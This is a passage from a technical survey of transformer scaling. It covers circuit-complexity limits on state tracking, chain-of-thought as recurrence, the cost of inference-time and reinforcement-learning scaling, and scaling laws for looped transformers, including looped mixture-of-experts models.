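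| Layers | Longest string (regular language) | Largest network (points) | Blank tokens for that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 512 |
| 32 | 64 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 48 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 3.5 × 10^13 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion | 9.9 × 10^27 |

The paper's figures for string length, 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, leave out the rounding. With 80 layers, depth hardly restricts state tracking in any text people use today. For connectivity in networks, the blank tokens become a bottleneck long before the layers do. The connectivity construction also uses some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models lack.

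Greater width is a poor substitute for depth. In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if the length of its vectors, or the number of blank tokens, grows polynomially in n. Unless TC0 equals NC1, such a transformer could follow the five-cup game at every length only if its width grew faster than any polynomial.

They also tested whether models learn what the theory permits. They trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. For each model size, they recorded how far into a sequence the best run remained at least 95% accurate. With vectors of 512 numbers (the model's width), their fitted line gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24 layers. Each doubling of the length took 4.8 more layers, close to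 the 4 in the construction. With 6 layers, doubling the width added only about 7 rearrangements. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need vectors of more than 10^14 numbers to match the 24-layer one. The trend is based on just four widths, from 128 to 1,024, so this extrapolation only illustrates how much less adding width helps than adding layers.

Developers usually add layers when they scale up a model, so larger transformers can follow longer games without any change of architecture. The infinite compute multiplier in the previous section assumed a baseline of fixed depth. If the baseline gets deeper with scale, a design that tracks state has an infinite multiplier only on sequences too long for the baseline's current depth. But some problems, such as checking whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent, require more than logarithmic depth, unless every problem that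 computers can solve in polynomial time also has a highly parallel solution.

### What the theorems leave open

No one has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC0 might, for all anyone has proved, contain every problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for language-model transformers with several layers that depends on no conjecture. A model with L layers cannot apply a certain series of functions one after another if

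Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of heads, d the length of the vectors and p the bits of precision. But the exponent is 1/16 for one layer and only 1/256 for two. Even if Hdp were just 2, a two-layer model would need a text of 2^256 tokens before the limit applied. The theorem settles a point of principle, but it doesn't restrict any model that someone could build.

A model that cannot solve a problem exactly can still be right nearly all the time. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore ask how accurate a shallow circuit can be on random inputs, and call the best possible accuracy the task's ceiling. For long sequences of the 60 even rearrangements, the ceiling is one in 60, the same as guessing (again, only if TC0 and NC1 differ). Other problems outside TC0 can have a ceiling close to 100%, in which case the theorem barely limits a model's accuracy. He and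 colleagues do not know the ceiling for the mathematics benchmarks in their experiments.

Even when a problem lies in TC0, training may not find a solution. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Parity is in TC0, yet their small transformers could not fit even the training examples for it, which suggests that optimization failed. None of the theories explained the whole pattern of results, and pretrained language models behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch.

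Mozer and colleagues attribute the success of transformers mainly to their ability to re-examine the entire input, which often turns a tracking problem into a retrieval problem. In the 1990s, researchers struggled to make recurrent networks retain one piece of information over a long gap, whereas a transformer can look it up. Because the whole input is available, a transformer can also compute parity in pairs, then in groups of four, and so on, without keeping a running total. A state also often consists of parts that the model can update separately, such as the locations of two characters in a story who move around independently.

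All of these limits apply to a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap only has to work out one new swap in each pass.

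## Written reasoning as a form of recurrence

A model that writes down where the cups are after every swap feeds the result of one forward pass into the next. These intermediate steps, written as tokens before the answer, are called a chain of thought. They get around the limit of a fixed number of layers without changing the architecture, but the model has to produce them one after another.

### How a token closes the loop

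Within one pass, each layer's results go only to the layers above it. But once the program has picked the next token, say "3" for the third cup, that token enters the first layer at the next position, so the lowest layer can use what the top layer computed. In a model with 32 layers, writing 1,000 tokens extends the longest chain of dependent layer steps from 32 to about 32,000.

This connection carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 37,000 carries about 15 bits, whereas the vector that produced it holds thousands of numbers. One token is enough for the five-cup game, whose 120 possible arrangements need only 7 bits. For a richer intermediate result, the model has to write more tokens or work part of it out again. Passing on the vector itself would avoid the loss, but people could no longer check the reasoning by reading it.

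### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a fixed-depth transformer gains from writing t(n) tokens before it answers a question of length n. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that such a model can solve. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE is defined the same way for working memory. A second upper bound is that the model can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

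Chains of about log n tokens add almost nothing to what the model can compute. The formula above limits a model with such chains to logarithmic space, and results in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta limit it to TC0, the same class as the model without a chain. This is because so few tokens allow only a modest number of different chains. For an input of a million symbols, 20 tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow about a million chains. A shallow circuit can test all of these in parallel, by checking whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it, and keep the chain that passes.

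With about n tokens, the model can write a new state after every input symbol, which is enough to recognize every regular language and so to solve the five-cup game at any length. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. All the results below assume a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the total text length.

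| Written tokens | What the model can solve | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | None |
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | Ordinary softmax attention |
| About n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps | For the positive half: saturated attention, projected pre-norm |
| About n² | Whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way links | Saturated attention, projected pre-norm, strict causal masking |
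| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Saturated attention, projected pre-norm, strict causal masking |

Saturated attention divides all its weight evenly among the highest-scoring tokens. Projected pre-norm lets a layer normalize a chosen part of its input vector instead of the whole vector. With strict causal masking, a position attends to earlier positions but not to itself. The proof depends on these changes, though they seem mild.

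For the positive results, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records one step. To find the symbol under the machine's current position, the model adds up all previous moves, looks for the last step at which the machine stood in the same place, and copies what it wrote there. Attention computes averages, however, so at step i the model has the position x only as x/i, and the divisor differs from step to step. Merrill and Sabharwal remove it by normalizing the numbers x/i and 1/i together with their negatives, which gives the same vector for every i:

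φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2(x² + 1))

The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if they encode the same position. But the dot product for positions 100 and 101 is already within five billionths of 1, a difference too small for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve. The construction therefore needs the growing precision that the theorem assumes, and is unlikely to describe how a trained model works. Merrill and Sabharwal also think that polynomially many passes through a large model are likely to be intractable in practice.

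*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can find such a procedure, teaching a one-layer transformer to track states with written steps, including for five-object rearrangements. How well this works beyond the training length depends on what the model tracks. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as when the state is the full arrangement, the model can handle much longer sequences. If the model tracks only a single object, many rearrangements have the same effect on that object and act as distractors for attention, so the model handles sequences only a constant factor longer than those it trained on. Further training on its own written steps, with the length doubled each round, extended the range in both the proof and the experiments. The proof covers a tiny model without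 position vectors on a synthetic task, so it shows that learning is possible but gives little indication of how much training a large language model would need.

### The cost of following 1,000 swaps

A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 2N = 14 billion FLOPs per token. If each swap takes one token to read and one to write, reading 1,000 swaps takes about 14 trillion FLOPs, and so does writing 1,000 steps. The model can read all the swaps in one forward pass, but it needs 1,000 sequential passes to write the steps. If writing a full arrangement takes five tokens instead of one, the writing requires 70 trillion FLOPs and 5,000 passes.

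A deeper model could track the swaps without writing out steps. The construction from the previous section, with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, needs 45 layers for 1,000 swaps. If the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, a 45-layer version of the same width has about 10 billion parameters. It uses about 20 trillion FLOPs to read the swaps, while the smaller model uses 28 trillion to read them and write its steps. The deeper model also finishes after 45 layer steps instead of more than 32,000. But the extra layers add computation to every token, even the easy ones, whereas written steps can be limited to the questions that need them. For 10,000 swaps, the deep model needs 61 layers, while the shallow one can use the same weights but writes ten times as much.

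Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, found the same trade-off for questions made up of smaller questions, such as which U.S. state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. A transformer can answer a question with n parts by writing n tokens but, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, not by writing only log n. Their chain-of-thought construction needs fewer parameters than their deep transformer, but its running time grows in proportion to n even with unlimited processors, while the deep transformer's grows only with the number of levels of nesting.

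### One long chain against many short ones

If sequential passes are slow, a model can instead run several short chains at the same time. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish three ways to use more compute on an answer: extend one chain, sample several complete answers and choose among them, or search over unfinished chains and drop the weak ones. They warn against comparing these methods on a single "budget" because the methods fail in different ways. If a single chain starts from a misconception, a later step has to correct it, while sampling many answers gives an imperfect checker more chances to accept a wrong one.

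On some problems, no realistic number of short chains can replace one long chain. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a shuffled list of links between numbered points, which formed two separate networks of identical shape. Given a starting point and two possible destinations, the model must decide which destination is in the same network as the start. One chain of polynomial length can solve this, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing, assuming that TC0 does not contain all of logarithmic space. This is because each constant-length chain amounts to a TC0 circuit and the vote adds only one more layer of counting, so the whole procedure stays in TC0.

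The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from a second theorem about "bridge" networks. These have d intersections in a row, each connected to the next by one path of l links and another of 2l links. The theorem assumes that a model can look up the neighbours of a point only after it has reached that point. A chain with slightly more than 2ld lookups then nearly always succeeds when d is large. The shortest route has only ld links, but a chain with slightly fewer than 1.5ld lookups does little better than guessing because it would have to be lucky at one intersection after another. The number of such chains needed for a vote among them to reach two-thirds accuracy grows exponentially with d. The lookup assumption is the weak point, and Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that it has no direct theoretical backing.

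Their experiments fit it well, though. They trained small four-layer transformers on bridge networks that also had dead ends. One model was trained on records of a depth-first search, which follows a path until it gets stuck and then backs up. On networks of depth 5, this model always found a valid route, while a model trained only on shortest routes never did. The second model's success rate matched the chance of picking the shortest route at random, 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), which is one in 768 at depth 5. At that rate, a 50% chance of at least one success would take about 530 samples at depth 5 and about 545,000 at depth 10.

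Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens, many of them used to describe a plan, before they did better than chance, and voting helped only beyond that point. Once chains are long enough, it is less clear whether to lengthen them further or add more of them. In the small-model experiments, a longer chain always beat more chains at the same total number of tokens, but according to the paper's discussion, parallel chains eventually become more efficient. Both findings concern one family of puzzles.

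The same paper offers a simple explanation of why reasoning gets longer under reinforcement learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had learned only direct routes, let it generate answers, and trained it further on the answers with a valid route. Some of these answers contained backtracking that was not in the original training data. After four rounds at depth 3, the share of valid routes had risen from 21% to 92%, and the chains had grown longer.

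### How accuracy grows with reasoning

Benchmark accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model generates. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used this trend in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) to examine how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He first measured how much better the reasoning model did when its answers were as long as the older model's, then how much it gained from writing longer answers, which were up to about 30 times as long on one benchmark.

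| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This result comes from one pair of models, and the straight line cannot continue up to 100%. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that returns diminish substantially at higher token budgets, and that longer reasoning is sometimes associated with abandoning a correct answer. The best reasoning length varied with problem difficulty.

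Errors also accumulate over a long calculation. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of open models from early 2025, on tasks such as parity and adding up to 500 numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly as exp(−n/ν), where n is the size of the problem and ν is the size at which performance has largely decayed. For addition, ν rose from about 26 with 1.5 billion parameters to about 364 with 70 billion. This could reflect a constant risk of error for each number added, about 3.7% for the smallest model and 0.27% for the largest. If the risk is constant in the same way, following 1,000 swaps correctly 90% of the time would require an error rate of about 0.01% per swap. The theorems about linear chains do not cover such errors, since they concern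 models that carry out every step correctly.

Larger models made fewer errors, with ν growing as N^0.69, so a tenfold increase in ν would take a model about 28 times as large. The length of correct answers grew as a power of problem size, and larger models showed no systematic improvement in this respect.

Reinforcement learning adds a further quantity to scale, the compute spent on training a model to reason. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate on unseen problems with an S-shaped curve instead of a power law, because that fit proved more stable. In the notation of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the curve is

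R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B the steepness. Several other groups use a simpler law in which the pass rate keeps rising with log C. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that both laws fit the observed runs almost perfectly and extrapolate reliably in mathematics to about twice the compute, while coding and planning are noisier.

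Doubling the compute is not enough to distinguish the two laws. With R₀ = 20%, A = 80% and B = 1, the S-curve reaches a 50% pass rate at C_mid. At twice that compute, the S-curve gives 60.0%, and its tangent at C_mid, a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, gives 60.4%. At ten times, the curve gives 75% and the line gives 85%, which is above the 80% ceiling. Fits of this quality therefore don't establish how close a model is to the point where more reinforcement learning stops helping.

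### Who pays for longer answers

Written reasoning changes scaling by letting a fixed-depth model solve problems that it probably cannot solve in one pass, and by giving developers a new way to use compute. But none of these results shows pretraining loss falling with a larger exponent. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the answer's length by the same factor. Developers train a model once, but it uses compute to reason for every answer, and longer answers also need more memory.

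Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that this cost will persist. His evidence is mainly a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in reasoning per answer raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. OpenAI's curves for the later model o3 also fit this slope.

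Ord argues that reinforcement learning was still good value at first because it started from so little compute. A tenfold increase from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total training cost by only about a tenth. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more such increases before they became too expensive, after which longer reasoning would be the main way left to improve performance with more compute.

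*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, disputes both steps. Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but it estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, through smaller models, shorter reasoning and better hardware. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to a factor of 5 a year. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 within two years.

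Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000, because it rests on a few points read off charts with the numbers removed from the horizontal axis. This objection is only partly fair, because Ord reproduces a later version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on it. The stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. Epoch AI cites experiments in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common alternative. Doubling the slope in Ord's chart would make reinforcement learning as effective as longer reasoning, but those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3.

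The two sides' claims about cost mostly apply to different buyers. Someone who wants last year's performance pays much less for it this year, but someone who always wants the best available answer may not pay any less. If each year's frontier model needs ten times as much compute per answer as the previous one would at the same date, and the price of a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year, the price of the best answer stays level or as much as doubles. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell fast, while much of the progress depended on costlier models. Epoch AI likewise expects, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, that a compute shortage would raise the price of access to frontier models even as cheaper models keep improving. So Epoch AI is right that a given capability doesn't stay expensive, but pushing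 the frontier through longer reasoning still has a recurring cost.

Cost per answer may be the wrong measure if the tasks are also getting larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests comparing the cost of an AI's work with what a person would charge for the same task. A model that moves from one-hour jobs to two-hour jobs at twice the price has become more capable without becoming less economical. The essay's author suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but the graphs illustrate the idea with invented data. A commenter on the essay suggests checking whether the cost per task doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

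## Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times within a single forward pass before it predicts the next token. This makes the model deeper without adding parameters. Each loop passes full vectors to the next, while written reasoning passes only a token from one forward pass to the next, but people can't read the vectors. The limits on state tracking remain unless the number of loops grows with the length of the text, because a fixed number of loops is still a fixed depth.

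### One forward pass, step by step

Most recent designs divide the layers into three parts. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, use two opening layers, a shared block in the middle and two closing layers. In their version with four loops, the block has four layers. The opening layers turn the embeddings of a text into vectors e. The shared block takes e as its starting state h₀ and computes h₁ from it. It then runs again with the same weights to compute h₂ from h₁, and so on up to h₄, which the closing layers turn into a prediction. For r loops,

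e = P(x)

h_t = R(h_{t−1}, e) for t = 1, …, r

y = C(h_r)

where x is the text, P the opening layers, R the shared block, C the closing layers and y the prediction. The model stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers but runs 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20. All positions in the text go through each loop together, so training stays parallel.

The block receives e again in every loop, so each loop works from the original input as well as the latest state. Before each loop, a learned matrix merges the two into one vector. In a test on small models with four loops, Schwethelm and colleagues got a loss of 2.793 with the learned matrix and 2.797 when they simply added e to the state. When they did neither, the loss was 7.400, which means training had failed.

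Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced looping in 2018 with the Universal Transformer, which applied a single shared layer repeatedly. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, four that it loops, and two closing layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose more loops for harder questions. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues instead looped the entire stack of layers four times. They trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. They report that these match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of benchmarks.

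### Fewer parameters for the same compute

Ouro's result shows a large saving in parameters, but not necessarily in compute. The 2.6-billion-parameter model runs all its layers four times, so each token takes roughly as much computation as in an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model.

A looped model can match an ordinary one in the number of layers it runs or in the number it stores, and the two choices require very different resources. The table gives figures from Schwethelm and colleagues for models of the same width. The last two rows assume texts of about 4,000 tokens and a chip with 80 GB of memory.

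| | Ordinary model | 8 loops, same depth | 8 loops, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers stored | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Layers run per token | 20 | 20 | 132 |
| Memory for weights (GB) | 2.55 | 0.98 | 2.57 |
| Billion FLOPs per generated token | 3.1 | 3.3 | 20.0 |
| KV cache per text (GB) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.71 |
| Texts the chip can handle at once | 105 | 108 | 16 |

Each loop produces its own keys and values, so the cache grows with the number of layers run. Compared with an unlooped model of equal depth, a looped model needs less than half the memory for weights. This hardly helps on a server, where caches take up most of the memory, but it could matter on a phone.

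### What one loop is worth

To isolate the value of a loop, Schwethelm and colleagues kept the computation per token nearly constant. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, at six compute budgets from 4.64 × 10^17 to 2.15 × 10^19 FLOPs. (One loop means an ordinary transformer.) Every model ran 20 layers, so more loops meant a smaller shared block. They then extended the Chinchilla formula to

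L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters in the opening and closing layers, and N_rec is the number in the shared block. The expression in brackets is the effective parameter count, the size at which an ordinary model would reach the same loss on the same amount of text. If φ were 1, running one block r times would be as good as having r different blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing.

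The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so a block that runs four times is worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different blocks. The four-loop version of an ordinary 20-layer model with a billion parameters stores eight layers and a small matrix for merging in the input, about 410 million parameters in all. Its effective depth is 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 unique layers, or 58% of 20. It performs like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as the one with a billion, because it also runs 20 layers.

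Looping four times has a compute multiplier of about 0.58. The table gives the multipliers for the other versions, along with the measured loss at the largest budget.

| Loops | Layers in the shared block | Stored parameters | Effective parameters | Loss at 2.15 × 10^19 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | 100% | 2.311 |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 75% | 2.340 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 58% | 2.362 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 46% | 2.403 |

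The formula assumes that φ and the exponents are the same at every scale, so the multiplier is constant by construction. The measurements roughly support this assumption. φ is 0.44 when fitted to the smaller budgets and 0.49 when fitted to the larger ones, both inside the interval. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one pair of models with about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, some 20 times the largest budget in the fit. The model with four loops still trailed by 0.061 nats, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 in the main experiment. With this recipe, looping is equivalent to losing a roughly constant share of compute, and there is no sign that looped models catch up at larger scales.

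Changes in training or design can move φ, however. For example, many developers save compute with truncated backpropagation, which stops the backward pass partway through the loops instead of covering them all. In Schwethelm and colleagues' version, it covers only the last half of the loops, which frees about 30% of the training compute per token for more text. This lowered the loss at a given budget, but it also lowered φ from 0.45 (the baseline refitted to the four smallest budgets) to 0.38, probably because the early loops no longer get a direct learning signal. The 410-million-parameter model would then be equivalent to one with only about 540 million. The lower loss came from training a wider model on more text, which hid the smaller benefit from looping, and the wider model takes more compute to run.

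Hyperconnections raised φ to 0.65, which would make the same model equivalent to an ordinary one with about 690 million parameters. They replace the single vector that passes between loops with two parallel ones. Learned weights mix the two into the block's input, and other learned weights set how much of the block's output goes into each. The model can therefore keep an earlier result in one vector while a loop works on the other, which may be why each loop becomes more useful. With four loops, hyperconnections add only 32 parameters. However, the ordinary baseline didn't have them and might also have improved with them, so 0.65 may overstate how much they help looping in particular.

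### More loops or more text

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, kept the number of parameters fixed and asked whether extra compute should go into more loops or more training text. They first had to deal with unstable training, a common problem in looped models. They write the update in each loop as

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R̄(h_t, e)

where A and B are matrices and R̄ is the contribution of the transformer layers. If A stretches the state by 10% in some direction, eight loops stretch it by more than a factor of two, and the numbers can get out of control. In runs that diverged, A had learned to stretch the state in this way. Parcae restricts A to a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so the old state shrinks in each loop unless the other two terms renew it. This allowed Prairie and colleagues to train at learning rates up to five times higher than an unmodified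 looped model could tolerate.

In experiments with models of 140 and 370 million parameters, the best number of loops grew with training compute C as C^0.40 and the best number of tokens as C^0.78. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. These factors multiply to more than ten because only the middle layers repeat and half of the loops skip the backward pass. The smaller model did best with two loops at 10^18 FLOPs and with ten at 6.4 × 10^19. On Core, an average over many benchmark tasks, looping raised its score from 15.0 to 16.2 at the larger compute budget but lowered it from 7.9 to 7.6 at the smaller budget.

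The benefit of looping grew with compute, but only against a baseline of fixed size. By the 6ND rule, an ordinary model with 140 million parameters needs about 76 billion tokens to use 6.4 × 10^19 FLOPs. That is more than 500 tokens per parameter, far above Chinchilla's ratio of 20, and most developers would train a larger model instead. The result is useful for a device with a fixed amount of memory, and it doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues. The same caution applies to Parcae's best-known comparison, in which a looped model with 770 million parameters nearly matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion (25.1 and 25.5 on Core). The looped model repeats the middle third of its layers eight times, so it runs 3.3 times as many layers as it stores and probably uses more compute per token than the larger model.

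Prairie and colleagues also varied the number of loops after training. The loss followed

L(T) = L_∞ + Z e^(−zT)

where T is the number of loops at generation and L_∞, Z and z are fitted constants. The gains levelled off near the average number of loops used in training. Users can therefore save compute by running fewer loops, but they can't make the model much better by running more. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, Ouro's developers also found no gains beyond the trained depth. This is a setback for Huginn's approach of adding loops for harder questions, at least in general language modelling.

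### A ceiling that more experts raise

If effective parameters grow as r^φ, enough loops can replace any number of parameters. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, find instead that the gain levels off. The three Meta researchers fitted more than 1,000 loss measurements from models with up to eight loops and up to a billion active parameters, the parameters that each token uses. Most were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Their formula for effective parameters is

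N_eff = N_act + κ₁m^(−θ) N_loop (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/(κ₂m^(−θ))))

N_act is the number of active parameters, N_loop is the number of those parameters in the repeated block, and m is the share of all parameters that are active. The fit gives κ₁ = 0.37, κ₂ = 1.40 and θ = 0.33. In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters, so m = 1. The repeated block in such a model is never worth more than 1.37 different blocks, however often it runs.

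If only an eighth of the parameters are active, m^(−θ) is about 2, so the maximum gain roughly doubles, as does the number of extra loops the model needs to get equally close to it. The proposed reason is that a token can go to different experts in each loop, which gives it access to new parameters. In models where each token uses an eighth of the experts at a time, tokens reached 1.7 times as many different experts in eight loops as in one.

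The next table uses both formulas to show how many different blocks a repeated block is worth.

| Loops | Dense, φ = 0.46 | Dense, Meta's formula | One-eighth active, Meta's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Upper limit | None | 1.37 | 1.73 |

The two dense columns differ even at two loops, where saturation should matter least. The teams used different data, optimizers and training lengths, so how much a loop helps seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

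The evidence for a ceiling comes from predictions on models left out of the fit. On dense models, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi used runs with up to eight loops to predict the loss with 16. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.009 for their formula, 0.031 for a power law with its own fitted φ, and 0.257 if every loop counted as a new block. Their formula also did best on a larger model (0.013, against 0.021 for the power law) and on longer training (0.005 against 0.007). They report the same ranking for mixture-of-experts models. The improvement matters because an error of 0.031 is about as large as the difference between one and two loops in Schwethelm and colleagues' experiment. Schwethelm and colleagues themselves describe r^φ as an approximation that holds before saturation. However, the test only doubled the number of loops, so it cannot establish the exact limit.

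According to Meta's formula, looping is useful mainly when memory is limited. For a training budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOPs and four-bit weights, the predicted best model uses two loops if the weights must fit into 1 or 3 GB. With 10 GB, it is a larger model with more experts and no looping.

The Meta team then compared two mixture-of-experts models, each trained with roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The smaller model used five loops, the number given by the formula.

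| | Looped five times | Not looped |
|---|---|---|
| Active / total parameters (billions) | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 2.9 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | about 3 | about 6 |
| Relative compute per generated token | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 27.0 | 39.8 |
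| Average of 14 benchmarks | 46.9 | 50.2 |

The looped model matches the larger one on reasoning with less than half the parameters, but it performs worse overall and takes almost twice as much compute to run. At equal training compute, looping again saves memory.

### Matching compute, parameters and cache

A dense looped model has to run more layers or store fewer parameters than an ordinary one. A mixture of experts avoids this tradeoff because extra experts add parameters without adding computation per token. *SMELT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, uses this to match looped and ordinary models on compute per token, total parameters and KV cache, typically to within 4%.

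One of its ordinary models has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, for a total of 18 layer passes. To offset the extra computation, the researchers shortened the vectors to 1,056 numbers. They then raised the number of experts to 288 per layer to restore the lost parameters, and used smaller attention heads to keep the cache about the same size. In tests on a model of about this width, two loops gave a loss of 1.926, compared with 1.945 without looping. Three and four loops helped less, with losses of 1.939 and 1.936, because the model had to be even narrower.

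The researchers trained 32 models with up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters, and the looped version had lower loss at every size. Depending on how sparse the model was, looping saved 7% to 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOPs (a compute multiplier of about 1.07 to 1.11) and 15% to 18% at 10^21 (about 1.17 to 1.22). The fitted scaling exponent was 0.250 with looping and 0.237 without, so looping would change scaling as well as improve efficiency.

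The evidence for lower loss is much stronger than that for a larger exponent. For the sparsest models, the 95% intervals for the saving overlap: 4% to 14% at the smaller budget and 8% to 25% at the larger one. Extrapolating to 10^22 FLOPs gives a saving of 20%, with an interval of 0% to 51%. The fits also use a separate irreducible loss E for each design, and E is 0.005 nats higher for the looped one. The researchers attribute this to noise, but a higher E tends to go with a larger exponent. If the difference in E were real, the ordinary models would eventually overtake the looped ones.

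The data and baseline design are internal to the developers, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. Using public data, Chen and colleagues found that adding loops during training improved the scaling exponent, but sharing weights alone did not. Their models were dense, so they didn't directly test SMELT's recipe.

### Reasoning against recall

All these comparisons may undervalue looped models if they rely on loss alone. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared a block of four layers, run up to 12 times, with ordinary models of the same depth. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth in both cases. On simple reasoning tasks, the slope was 1.19 times as steep for added loops as for added layers, even though loops add no parameters. Chen and colleagues summarize the broader finding that, at equal depth, looped models do about as well as ordinary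 ones on reasoning but much worse on memorization.

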